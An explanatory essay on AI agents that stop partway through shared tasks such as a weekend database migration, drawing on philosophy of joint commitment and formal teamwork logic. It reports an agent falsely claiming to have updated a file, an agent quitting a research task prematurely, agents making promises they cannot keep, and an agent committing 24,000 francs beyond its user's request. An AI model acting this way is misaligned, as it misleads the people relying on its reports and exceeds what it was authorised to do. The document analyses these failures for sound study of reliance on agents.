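# Relying on AI partners that may stop partway through a shared task

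## What it means for an AI partner to withdraw from a shared task

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out long jobs with little supervision. They read files, run commands and choose each step based on the last. People now share work with these agents, and an agent may stop before the work is complete. It may refuse to continue, meet an obstacle it cannot get past, lose track of something it promised, or be switched off by its supplier. Well before these agents existed, philosophers, psychologists and roboticists had studied what partners in a shared task expect of one another and when it makes sense to depend on a partner. Much of that work assumed that the partner was human, or at least would still be available the next day.

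For example, a company might have an administrator and an AI agent divide the job of moving its customer records to a new database over a weekend. After the office closes on Friday, the agent starts copying the records, converting each table to the new format and redirecting the company's programs to the new database as it goes. The administrator approves the conversion rules and tests each batch. At two on Sunday morning, the agent stops. Invoicing now runs on the new database and ordering on the old one. Each database holds changes that the other lacks, and staff won't be able to use either on Monday.

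An agent that stops halfway through a migration leaves the company worse off than if it had never started, because the company would still have its old system, which was perhaps slow but worked. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back from acting, gives the general reason that in multi-step work, an irreversible early action limits the corrections available later. An agent with access to a company's systems has already changed them when it stops partway, unlike a chatbot that breaks off mid-answer.

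### The terms, by way of the migration

The migration is a *joint action*, meaning that two or more agents coordinate their actions to bring about one result. *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006) offered a working definition of this sort for psychology, using examples such as people carrying a heavy object together, and roboticists have since adopted it. Two administrators migrating separate databases in the same office are not acting jointly, even if their work is similar.

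A *commitment* is an undertaking to do something that another party may count on. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) divides it into an assurance by one party, an expectation that the other party forms as a result, and both parties' knowledge that this has happened. Computer scientists prefer a more formal definition. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) represents a commitment as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩: debtor x owes creditor y the action α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. For example, once an administrator has approved the rules, an agent must copy the tables for her by Sunday night unless she releases it. *Release* is the cancellation of a commitment by someone entitled to cancel it, normally the creditor, so an agent that declares itself excused has not been released.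 Some philosophers add that partners in a joint action hold a *joint commitment*, which belongs to them together and which, on some accounts, neither may cancel alone.

Whether an AI can have commitments in any demanding sense is disputed, but people react to AI partners without settling that question. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, distinguish commitment in the strict sense, an obligation that arises when one party gives an assurance and the other acknowledges it, from the mere *sense* that someone is committed. They describe a man whose phone battery dies just as he needs the address of a party, and who gets angry at the phone as though it had betrayed him. He would presumably deny that the phone owed him anything. On Sunday morning, the administrator may well feel betrayed by the AI in the same way, even while denying that it owed anything.

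*Reliance* is acting on a plan that succeeds only if the partner does its part. The administrator relies on the agent when she schedules the old server's removal for Monday, even if she isn't sure the agent will finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Trust" cites Richard Holton's view that relying on something happening only requires planning around the supposition that it will. *Trust* adds the view that the partner owes us its part and would wrong us by dropping it. Annette Baier, whom the same entry discusses, held that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance, such as reliance on an alarm clock, can end only in disappointment. Fernandez Castro and colleagues similarly distinguish descriptive expectations, which are predictions, from normative ones, whose frustration brings blame or a demand for reasons. If the administrator only predicted that the agent would finish,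 she will be surprised to find it stopped, but if she thought it owed her the work, she will also want an explanation. Most of her practical decisions depend only on reliance, so she can make them without settling whether software can betray her.

An AI partner *withdraws* when it stops doing its part before the shared task is complete, for whatever reason. The damage depends on the notice it gives and the other party's fallback. *Notice* is a warning that comes early enough for the other party to change plan. If the agent reports on Friday afternoon that it will not convert the payment table, the administrator can postpone the job or do that table herself. The same message on Sunday, after the agent has redirected the invoicing program, comes too late to be notice. The *fallback* is what she can still achieve without the agent, by restoring Friday's backup, finishing by hand, or bringing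 in another AI. Her fallback changes during the job: on Friday evening it is a complete working system, but by Saturday night, if nobody has kept the backup current, it may be a long manual reconciliation of two databases that disagree. She depends on the agent most in the middle of the job, when doing without it is hardest.

### Five ways an agent can stop

**Refusal on principle.** While converting the payment table, the agent finds entries suggesting that the company has been billing customers for contracts they cancelled, and it declines to continue. The model makes this decision based on values and limits that its developer trained into it. Anthropic discusses a similar case in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In that case, an agent finds evidence of a massive fraud partway through a task, and Anthropic would prefer that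 it raise concerns or decline to continue rather than do anything more drastic. The same passage compares Claude to a surgeon, who should turn down a doubtful operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. When the evidence appears only after work has begun, declining to continue conflicts with the advice against stopping partway.

This can happen often enough to need its own category. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, distinguishes reasons to abstain that are present before execution from those that arise at run time, and includes legitimate tasks that become infeasible, unjustified or harmful midway. The administrator could have partly foreseen the withdrawal. Anthropic publishes a short list of things Claude should never do under any instructions, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and she can easily see that a customer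 database involves none of them. But Anthropic leaves most of Claude's decisions to a weighing of costs and benefits, and she has no list to check for those.

**A more urgent task.** Suppose the same agent also monitors the company's website, the site goes down on Saturday night, and the agent leaves the migration to repair it. The choice may belong to the agent, or to whoever wrote its order of priorities. Michael and Salice ask what keeps human partners to a commitment, which forecloses other options, when a better option appears. They describe a further problem for robots. A machine programmed to take whichever option it values most would seem unable to resist a tempting one, while a machine programmed to honour its commitments might seem to be merely following its program. If someone had written the priorities down and shown them to the administrator, she could have foreseen that the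 agent would leave the migration if the website failed, but not that it would fail that night.

**Reaching a limit and handing back.** The agent finds that it lacks permission to write to one part of the new database, says so, and returns the work. This is a *hand-back*, a withdrawal in which the AI explicitly returns the work or the controls to the human. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, build test cases of this kind, such as a repair job in which the agent can read the source folder but not change it. They mark the step at which the agent has enough evidence to conclude that only outside help will restore progress. They call it *premature handoff* when the agent stops before that point without having tried a reasonable remedy, and *over-persistence* when it carries on well past that point. The escalation ticket in their set-up should state the obstacle, the evidence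 for it, the remedies already tried, why outside help is necessary, what help is requested and the condition for resuming work. A ticket like that could save the administrator hours on Sunday morning.

An agent can send what looks like a hand-back without having reached any limit. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which an agent assigned a full research project sketched a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and said it was ready for the next instruction. It had worked for about 65 seconds and had written no experiment code. That agent chose to stop, but in other cases the operator has in effect made the choice beforehand by capping the agent's running time or the number of commands it may issue. The administrator can look up such a cap on Friday, but she can only estimate the limits of the agent's ability from how it has done on similar jobs.

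**Silent lapse.** On Saturday the agent promises to check the record counts on Monday morning and report anything missing. Monday comes and no report arrives. The promise may have dropped out of the agent's memory, or the agent may never have been able to keep it. Tang and colleagues call the latter an *empty commitment*, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime (the software that decides when it runs) can carry out. They distinguish three kinds. The agent may lack the capability, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool. It may not be running at the promised time and have no scheduler to start it. Or it may promise something on behalf of a third party it cannot instruct, such as a call from the database vendor. In a related case, the agent has a tool that could fulfil the promise but doesn't call it.

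"Withdrawal" is a slightly strained word for a partner that could never have started, but the administrator is in the same situation, because she has planned around work that nobody is doing and nobody has told her. The relevant choice came when someone configured the agent without a scheduler, and nobody decided on Saturday to let her down. Of all the withdrawals described here, an empty commitment is the easiest to detect beforehand, since anyone who knows the agent's tools and runtime can see that the promise will fail as soon as it is made. Users seldom have that information. According to Tang and colleagues, the model rarely has it either, because the companies that deploy agents give them descriptions of their tools but almost never tell them whether they will run again.

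**Removal from outside.** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to disable both models abruptly for every customer. A migration that began on Fable 5 that evening would have lost its agent the same evening, and neither the administrator nor the agent would have had any say. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available as fallbacks (Fortune, 2026). The restrictions lasted more than two weeks. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says that by 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again and Mythos 5 was returning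 to a group of US organizations approved by the government.

I would argue that ordinary outages also count as withdrawal, based on how users experience them, though people who test agents have good reason to treat them separately.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, assigns every run a single reason for ending. Runs that end because of the agent's own behaviour or a resource limit count towards its score, while runs that end in a server error are repeated. This is fair to the agent, but the administrator still loses her weekend if a server error stops the work.

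### Withdrawal and error

Suppose instead that the agent finishes on Sunday evening but has swapped day and month in every date. The company has a serious problem because the agent did its part badly, but the agent did not withdraw. The administrator needs checks on finished work to guard against such errors, whereas preparing for withdrawal requires someone or something able to take over unfinished work.

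*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classifies what goes wrong when people delegate to agents. It lists "premature termination", stopping before the task is complete, separately from ignoring an instruction or departing from an agreed plan. It leaves out outages and plain inability because its subject is how agents conduct themselves. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent has to consider those too, since either can leave her with a half-finished task.

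Some cases are borderline. One user in Mittal and colleagues' material learned that an agent had not updated one of fifteen files, though it had reported doing so. Mittal and colleagues reasonably class this as misrepresentation, but for the person waiting on that file it is also a withdrawal. It is worse than an open refusal because the false report removes any reason to look for a substitute. The opposite case is an agent that keeps running all night without making progress, when its partner might be better off if it stopped.

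### Two senses of "predictable"

A withdrawal can be predictable because the human knows what triggers it or because she knows how often it happens. If an agent always stops when it meets a medical record, an administrator can search the tables before the job starts, move any medical records herself and leave the agent the rest. If an agent abandons one weekend job in twenty for reasons nobody has identified, she can use that rate to decide whether to go ahead and how much to spend on backups, but not to work out which weekend to avoid or which table to move herself.

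Sebanz and colleagues argue that, in human joint action, knowing which events lead to which actions lets people prepare responses to events that are still a considerable time off. A pedestrian who sees a red light, for example, can predict, without watching any driver, that the cars will probably stop. This knowledge helps less when people cannot tell whether the triggering event will occur. An administrator may know that the agent will leave if the website fails, but not whether the website will fail on Saturday.

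Knowing the conditions under which an agent will stop also affects its commitment differently from knowing how often it stops. Michael and Salice observe that credible commitments make behaviour predictable even as desires and interests change. A predictable withdrawal can be consistent with such a commitment, because a condition that both parties know can be part of the terms. If the agent agrees to copy every table except those with medical records, it breaks no promise when it stops at a table that has them. A failure rate of one in twenty cannot be included in the same way, because a promise to finish the work on nineteen weekends out of twenty does not commit the agent to finishing it on any particular weekend.

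When the administrator plans her next migration, she faces four questions. The first is whether it is rational to rely on the agent, given her fallback and the harm a halt at the midpoint would do. That depends on a *reliance threshold*, the minimum probability of the agent staying that makes relying on it better than working alone. The second is what changes if she can predict the withdrawal, and whether knowing the conditions under which the agent withdraws changes more than knowing how often it does. The third is which mechanisms help, such as early notice, a record of completed work, or a second agent on standby. The fourth is how far experience with human teams carries over. According to Michael and Salice, people acting together typically feel bound to stay until they reach the goal or all agree to stop, and contracts, reputation and the prospect of guilt help keep them there. It is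 not at all clear which of these, if any, would have kept the agent working past two on Sunday morning.

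## Philosophical accounts of joint commitment and whether an AI can be held to one

Philosophers of joint action agree that a partner who quits partway through is normally open to criticism, but they disagree about why. Michael Bratman thinks the partner is primarily irrational. Margaret Gilbert thinks he has broken a joint commitment that he could not rescind alone. T. M. Scanlon, writing about promises, would ask whether he gave an assurance and failed to honour it. All three had human beings in mind. An AI agent might be open to one of these criticisms and not the others, so the administrator whose migration is half finished has more reason to care about the differences than two people out for a walk do.

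### Bratman: intentions that depend on each other

Bratman's 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity" starts from the features that distinguish people who cooperate from people who merely avoid colliding. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists three: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman then works out what each participant must intend for those features to be present.

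1. Each participant intends that they do the thing together. The administrator intends that she and the agent migrate the database, which is more than intending to test her own batches.
2. Each intends to get there by way of the other's intention and through subplans that mesh, meaning that both can succeed at once. If the agent plans to redirect invoicing on Saturday while she plans to send Saturday's invoices from the old system, their subplans do not mesh.
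3. Neither coerces the other.
4. Each intention has a minimum of stability. In at least some circumstances where the partner needs help, the participant would stay with the activity and give it. Two singers who would each let the other flounder at the first wrong note may sing a duet intentionally, but they are not cooperating.
5. The participants know all this about each other, and they adjust to each other's intentions and actions as the work proceeds.

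Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on who should pay when AI agents cause harm, restates the list with the condition that each participant persists as long as the other does. That condition belongs to Bratman's later work, *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), which calls it persistence interdependence. Each party's intention will continue, other things equal, if but only if the other's does. Two people travelling to Boston may be in this position because neither would enjoy going alone, neither could manage the trip alone, or they have exchanged promises. The administrator depends on the agent for the second reason, since she cannot finish by Monday on her own.

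If one of the travellers knowingly fails to board the plane, he is irrational, other things equal, because he is acting against a plan he still holds. Bratman treats whether he has also wronged his companion as a separate question, which requires a moral premise to answer, such as one about a promise or reliance that he deliberately encouraged. Bratman doubts that every shared intention creates obligations, because people can walk together briefly or engage in torture together. Two readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist of self-interest, can also insist on "no obligations" and still play well together in a string quartet.

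On Bratman's view, the agent that stops at two on Sunday morning may have wronged nobody. The administrator's intention was to last only as long as the agent's, so she may also drop the joint plan and make another without asking anyone. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary, so an AI could fail one of them and still act jointly in some other way.

### Gilbert: leaving takes the other's agreement

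Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, imagines Sue Jones and Jack Smith side by side on a road. Each wants to go on walking next to the other, each knows that the other wants this, and they may even have said so. Gilbert argues that this is not enough for them to be walking together. If Jack draws ahead and they merely have matching goals, Sue may find him foolish or inconsiderate, but she has no special right to complain. If they are on a walk together, both understand that she is entitled to call out "Jack!" with some impatience. Gilbert argues that this entitlement comes from a joint commitment, which people form by openly expressing their willingness to accept the goal jointly. The commitment binds no one until everyone has expressed this willingness, and after that no one can release himself from it.

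In an example from Gilbert's lecture *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), José and Marta are walking to the bank together when he tells her that he is going back home. Marta may well feel that he is out of line, because he should have obtained her agreement first. She has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping, which a bystander does not obviously have. Having that standing does not make it right, all things considered, to use it, and José may even be morally required to leave. His obligation to Marta is not a moral one in the usual sense. On Gilbert's view, people who do wrong together owe each other their parts in it, even though morality forbids them to perform those parts. An agent that stops converting the payment table because it has found fraudulent billing could therefore be right to stop, yet open to rebuke for stopping without the administrator's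 agreement.

Joint commitment need not make work grim, according to Gilbert's reply to Bratman, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*. Partners need not issue the rebukes they are entitled to, and they are obligated to help a struggling partner if that is the most efficient way to reach the goal.

Gilbert's case rests largely on what readers will find natural to say about Jack and Marta. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* reports how a large sample of people without philosophical training judged controlled scenarios. Their answers suggested some links between commitment and joint action, but gave no evidence that the people acting consider commitment essential to it. This is awkward for Gilbert, whose stated subject is what people mean when they speak of doing things together. It does little to support Bratman, though, because his example of the Ayn Rand readers also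 depends on the reader's intuition.

### Scanlon: promises as assurance

Scanlon's account, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies with or without a joint activity. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something. He knows she wants to be assured of it, he means to assure her, and all this is common knowledge between them. Then, unless he has some special justification, he must do it or get her consent not to. The duty would hold even in a society with no practice of promising, because it comes from her interest in being able to count on what he will do.

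Scanlon also describes a weaker duty. Someone who leads another person to expect something, without assuring her of it, must take reasonable steps to prevent her from suffering a loss as a result. A timely warning is often enough, but not after a promise, because the person who received the promise wanted the thing done and not merely a chance to make other arrangements. If the administrator only assumed that the agent would convert the payment table, a message on Friday afternoon fulfills whatever duty anyone owed her. If she asked for an assurance and got one, the same message limits the damage, but she can still object.

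An assurance commits only the person who gives it. In that respect it fits the migration better than Gilbert's example of two people walking together, since the administrator promises the agent nothing. But Scanlon requires a promisor to know what the other person wants and intend to satisfy it. It is doubtful that the agent meets this requirement, though the company that sells it as able to finish a migration unattended over a weekend meets it quite easily.

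### Trust or reliance

Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment depends on the idea that trusting someone means counting on her good will. Katherine Hawley, in "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014), replaces good will with commitment. On her account, both trusting and distrusting someone to do something involve believing that she has a commitment to do it. We trust her if we also rely on her to meet that commitment, and distrust her if we do not. Neither attitude is appropriate where there is no commitment. If an administrator keeps an AI agent away from the payroll because it abandons one job in five, she is declining to rely on it, but on Hawley's account she does not distrust it unless she believes it had committed to finishing.

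People can plainly rely on an AI, but trust requires more. On Baier's account the machine must have good will, and on Hawley's it must have a commitment. In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) would reserve the word "trust" for conscious partners and speak of reliability in other cases. They acknowledge that roboticists can make people trust a machine by making it look or behave like a human being, and that this may help the interaction. They object that such trust rests neither on data about the machine nor on a justified belief about its psychology. This objection has practical force for anyone whose AI partner may stop partway through a task, because an agent's considerate tone is no evidence that it will keep running long enough to finish. On Hawley's account, trust in an AI could still be fitting if something without feelings can have a commitment.

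### Planning on a partner and holding it to account

Fernandez Castro and colleagues describe two views of what commitments are for. On the functional view, which they take from John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie, commitments reduce uncertainty. A partner may not know whether the other wants to take part, how they will divide the work, or whether both know that these matters are settled. A commitment stabilizes expectations about all three, so that each partner can predict the other and plan. This view doesn't require either partner to feel bound. If an AI agent's tools, instructions and past record make it predictable enough for an administrator to schedule the removal of an old server, she already has the predictability she needed from a commitment.

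On the normative view, the person who receives a commitment may also demand that it be kept, and the one who made it must answer for a failure. Fernandez Castro and colleagues illustrate this with Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round a space museum from 2002 to 2005. They propose that if the visitor stops following, the robot should halt, look back and wait, then approach and ask whether everything is all right. If the robot is at fault and the visitor shouts "Wait for me!", it should recognise the complaint, apologise and slow down. They had not built any of this when they wrote. In the museum, Rackham's commitments had mattered mostly while the task was being set up and hardly at all during the tour.

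They regard the two views as complementary, which seems right for a guide that walks too fast. This is harder to apply to a partner that has left. Only a robot still on the tour can apologise and slow down, and after a supplier switches an agent off, nobody in the session can recognise a complaint. The administrator can still use the functional view by lowering her estimate and planning differently next time, but to use the normative view she has to find somebody else to answer her complaint.

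Michael and Salice show that a person can feel a commitment exists merely because one agent wants an outcome and another's contribution is crucial to it. In their example, two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together on a balcony every afternoon without ever having agreed to, until one day Polly does not come. The longer the habit has lasted, the more she seems to owe Pam an explanation. She seems to owe it even more if Pam has stopped carrying a lighter because Polly always brings one, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there. Twenty successful weekends with an AI agent could produce the same feeling in the administrator who relies on it. This repetition is at least some evidence that the agent will finish again, but the administrator's effort may not be. Pam's climb can move Polly, who knows about the stairs and would feel bad, but the administrator's lost sleep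 gives an AI agent no reason to stay unless its developers have trained it to take such things into account.

### Between tool and partner

Perhaps an AI can be something between a tool, which owes nothing, and a full partner. Strasser and Wilby defend this middle category in *The AI-Stance* by attacking two arguments that would exclude machines from joint action. Donald Davidson held that nothing acts intentionally without a large, coherent web of beliefs and desires. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals appear to take part in joint action without one, and that a sharp line between those who can act intentionally and those who can't would require children to cross it all at once. John Searle tied intentions and consciousness to biology, but Strasser and Wilby suggest that the way living things satisfy the conditions for agency may be one of several. They conclude that some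 machines can take part in a minimal form of joint action in which the human must meet more demanding conditions than the machine.

Strasser and Wilby do not think that this makes the machine a moral agent. They write that it makes little sense to blame even a sophisticated computer for breaking down in the middle of an important task. The middle category thus gives the administrator a partner whose plans can mesh with hers but which she has no standing to rebuke. This is close to Bratman's quartet and very different from the case of Marta and José.

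Schmidt and Loidolt divide the possibilities into finer categories, based on whether the human and the machine share a goal and on how far people have foreseen what the machine may do.

| Kind of interaction | Goal | What people foresee | In the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Separate goals; each takes the other's activity into account | All or part of the machine's objective | A backup program that waits while the administrator uses the server |
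| Collaboration | A common goal, which the human sets | The machine's whole range of behaviour | A script that copies tables in a fixed order |
| Cooperation | A common goal, which the human sets | Only part of that range | The AI agent |
| Social partnership | Any of the above | Not the deciding matter; the partners are conscious and broadly on a par | A second administrator |

Schmidt and Loidolt count collaboration and cooperation as joint action in a basic sense, but find joint commitments only in social partnership. They argue that a machine without experience could at most copy the outward look of a commitment, because it would lack the inner affirmation. In their view, roboticists nearly always build on Bratman because his account is the easiest to restate as information processing, whereas the others seem to need a subject who experiences something. If they are right, an AI agent,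 the kind of machine whose behaviour people foresee least, has no commitment to make up for that unpredictability.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, are less inclined to draw lines. They treat agency as a profile of capacities that a system can have to different degrees, including representing the world, pursuing goals, planning, learning and acting without outside control. The more sophisticated profiles include joint planning and regulating oneself by norms. They note that human operators currently specify most of the goals, and the agent forms only subgoals and plans. This would make Bratman's first condition the hardest for today's agents to meet. An agent may well have a detailed plan for copying the tables, but it is not obvious that it also intends that *we* migrate the database.

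### An agent that will certainly stop under condition C

A sceptic might argue that the agent that always stops when it meets a medical record (condition C) is not committed to the task. Being committed to a task means sticking to it when something pulls the other way, but under C this agent will drop the task whatever the administrator says and however much depends on it. The supposed commitment therefore fails exactly where she would need it. She can only predict that the agent will copy tables until it meets a medical record, much as she can predict that an electric kettle will heat water until it boils.

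This shows only that the agent is not committed to finishing whatever happens, which is true of almost everyone. A mountain guide who will certainly turn back in a thunderstorm has still committed herself to her clients, because she will not turn back for a better-paid booking. Outside C, she continues the climb despite having other options, some of them attractive, whereas a kettle never has other options. An agent that receives a competing request on Saturday and carries on with the migration because it told the administrator it would is at least a candidate for the same description as the guide. C must also exclude some situations, because "I will stay unless I judge it better to leave" gives the administrator nothing to plan on.

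On Bratman's account, what the two parties can intend depends largely on how likely C is and who knows about it. If both know that the database contains medical records, they cannot consistently intend that the agent copy all of it, since both believe that it will stop. They can instead intend to divide the job and leave the medical tables to her, in which case the agent's stopping is part of subplans that mesh. If the records are only a remote possibility, both can intend the full migration. Persistence interdependence holds "other things equal", and when C occurs, other things are not equal. The agent also has the minimum stability that the 1992 paper requires, provided that it would stay and help in some circumstances outside C. If it then finds a medical record and stops, it is following its plan and cannot be criticised as irrational.

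The result changes if the developer knows about C but the administrator does not. The administrator then wrongly believes that the agent's intention will last as long as hers, and the condition that everything relevant be in the open is not met. Bratman's conditions therefore no longer show that she and the agent share an intention to migrate the whole database, even if C never occurs and the job goes perfectly.

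For Gilbert, the terms of a joint commitment depend on what the parties have made plain to each other, and hardly at all on how likely one of them is to stop. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk on, on the understanding that they will walk together for as long as it suits them both. When Patty says she is stopping, Fred is unlikely to object because their understanding allowed for it, yet they were still walking together until then. If a joint commitment can include an exit clause that broad, it can also include a narrow one that lets an AI agent stop a migration over medical records, provided the agent states it and the administrator accepts it. If neither mentions it, the commitment covers the whole migration, and the agent needs the administrator's agreement to stop, even if it was always certain to stop.

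If the administrator had merely read in the developer's documentation that the agent always stops at medical records, she would presumably still be entitled to object when it did. Gilbert argued that common knowledge of two people's goals does not create an entitlement, and by the same reasoning, common knowledge of a habit should not cancel an existing one. Marta may know that Jose always turns back at the corner and still be entitled to object when he does. Publishing a list of stopping conditions would therefore help the administrator plan but would not excuse the agent for stopping. The agent would be excused only if someone had raised the condition with her before the work started and she had agreed to it.

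Gilbert treats incapacity separately. A walker who cannot go on will probably say so without asking permission, and the fitting response is to acknowledge it. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* adds that the language of incapacity is powerful "whether used honestly or not". Chatbots often decline a request with the words "I can't". This is accurate when an agent lacks permission to write to a table, but an agent that training has disposed to refuse may be claiming an excuse it is not due. One could argue, though, that a disposition strong enough to make stopping certain is itself an incapacity. The distinction matters to the administrator because she can grant a missing permission in a minute but may be unable to do anything about a refusal.

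All of this assumes that an agent can enter a joint commitment. Gilbert requires each party to express personal readiness for the commitment and calls the process broadly psychological. On Schmidt and Loidolt's view, no present machine has any readiness to express. If so, the agent has no joint commitment, conditional or not, because it lacks experience. The certainty that it will stop under C is not what disqualifies it, and would not disqualify a human partner either.

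### What an AI partner lacks

Even someone who rejects the argument from experience has to reckon with several differences of structure between an agent and a human colleague. (How differently people actually behave towards the two is a matter for experiments.)

A contract can hold a human partner to a task because, as Michael and Salice note, it attaches a penalty to backing out. An AI agent bears no such penalty, since it has no wages to lose. A fine would fall on its supplier, who might then train the next version to be more persistent, but that would not help with the run already under way on Saturday night.

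A developer can change an AI agent's dispositions between one weekend and the next, whereas a colleague's character changes slowly and no third party can rewrite it that quickly. Chai and Railton recall a release of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after a change apparently meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic. The administrator's twenty good weekends are evidence about the model that did the work, but after an update she may be relying on a different model under the same name.

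It is also unclear who made the promise. The session that promised on Saturday to check the record counts may have ended, and another session of the same model may open on Monday, with or without the notes. Chai and Railton describe the unity of the "self" in AI agents as an unsolved problem. A person who forgets a promise is still the person who made it, and others can remind her. With an agent, one first has to decide whether the commitment belonged to the session, the model, or the whole arrangement of model, memory and scheduler. The last seems the most sensible for practical purposes, because only the whole arrangement could keep the promise.

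Finally, on Gilbert's account, each party to a joint commitment has standing to rebuke the other. If either Marta or José stops abruptly, the other may complain. But if the administrator goes home on Saturday afternoon and leaves the agent waiting for approvals that never come, few people would say that the agent is entitled to rebuke her. Gilbert derives each party's standing from having helped to make the joint commitment, so a relation in which only one side could complain looks more like giving an order than like acting together. A designer could make the agent protest, just as Rackham was meant to stop and look back at a straying visitor. The protest might well bring the administrator back to her desk, but it would not show that she owed the agent anything.

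### Firms, contracts and tort law

One objection to the demand for experience is that human institutions already make commitments without having feelings. A haulage firm that promises delivery by Friday feels no guilt if it is late. Its drivers come and go, and a new manager can change its policies overnight, but customers still hold it to its promise because it has assets that a court can reach and records that outlast its employees. Schmidt and Loidolt could point out that a firm consists of conscious people, but the customer's claim does not depend on whether any of them felt bound.

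A firm's promises would be worth little if, like an agent, it had no property and could not be sued. The comparison with a firm therefore gives less support to holding the agent to a commitment than to an arrangement in which the supplier or the deploying company undertakes to finish the migration and the agent is merely its means of doing so. The administrator could then hold that company to the commitment, even if it is not the party she was working with on Saturday night.

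Yao takes a similar approach, using tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In Yao's view, present AI systems form no shared intentions and have no commitments, but they produce a "functional illusion" of shared activity that leads people to reduce their oversight. Yao therefore uses Bratman's conditions only to diagnose where an interaction went wrong, and leaves the allocation of blame to doctrines that courts already apply to contractors, professionals, and employees who depart from their employer's work to pursue their own ends. The main evidence would be the log of the interaction, which a court would examine to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A California statute, AB 316, bars developers and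 users of an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

All four of Yao's cases concern systems that did something harmful: the sponsorship, invented court decisions in a legal brief, conversations that encouraged self-harm, and a published attack on a software maintainer. None involves an agent that simply stopped. The common law generally treats a mere failure to do promised work as a matter for contract, so the administrator would have to start with what the supplier's terms say about finishing a job. The log could still help her, since it would record what the agent told her it would do and whether it mentioned any conditions for stopping.

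## Formal rules for an agent that drops a shared goal

Around the time that Bratman and Gilbert were writing about duets and walks, some AI researchers took up the question of quitting because they wanted to design machines that could work in teams. Such a machine needs a rule for what to do when it discovers that the team's goal is out of reach. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed that a member may decide on its own to stop pursuing the goal, but must then try to let the others know.

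### The convoy

Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and coordinate by signs and rules of the road, but nobody would call them a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's *On Acting Together* (1990) had already set out the logic, using a convoy of two cars in which driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this.

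If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can no longer intend to lead B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery and leave A to wonder why. The arrangement is shaky even if neither happens, because each driver can misread the other. When A makes an odd turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way and drive on. B may even hesitate to stop for a failing engine because he can't be sure how A will interpret the stop. Bratman's persistence interdependence, on which each party continues if and only if the other does, looks vulnerable to the same misreadings.

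### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues first define a *persistent goal* for a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, its reason for pursuing p, no longer holds. "Believes" and "wants" are operators in a formal logic, so the definition does not depend on whether a machine experiences anything.

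This can't be extended to a team just by replacing belief with *mutual belief*, in which each member believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The extended definition fails when one member learns something alone. If x discovers that p is impossible, x has to drop p, so the two no longer share the goal. But the definition requires them to share it until they mutually believe it is impossible, and y doesn't know yet. They therefore never had a joint goal of that kind.

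Levesque and colleagues therefore ask less of each member. A member has p as a *weak goal* in any of three situations: it is still pursuing p; it believes that p is already true and wants this to be mutually believed; or it believes that p never will be true and wants that to be mutually believed. Two agents then have a *joint persistent goal* p, relative to a reason q, under these conditions:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
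2. They mutually believe that both want it to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

If the agent in the migration finds that the job cannot succeed because nobody can give it access to the new payment table, it drops the goal, and the joint persistent goal ends at that moment. Levesque and colleagues prove that the agent then acquires a new persistent goal to make the impossibility mutually believed. It may stop copying at once, but it has to keep trying to reach the administrator. In the convoy, B has to signal when he knows his way, and A goes on assuming that B is behind him until he gets a signal.

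Under this rule, members should carry on despite considerable doubt and risk wasting their work, even if they suspect that their partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues defend this by arguing that the partner is committed to telling the others if the goal is futile, and that a team whose members quit at the first suspicion would fall apart. They compare the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off.

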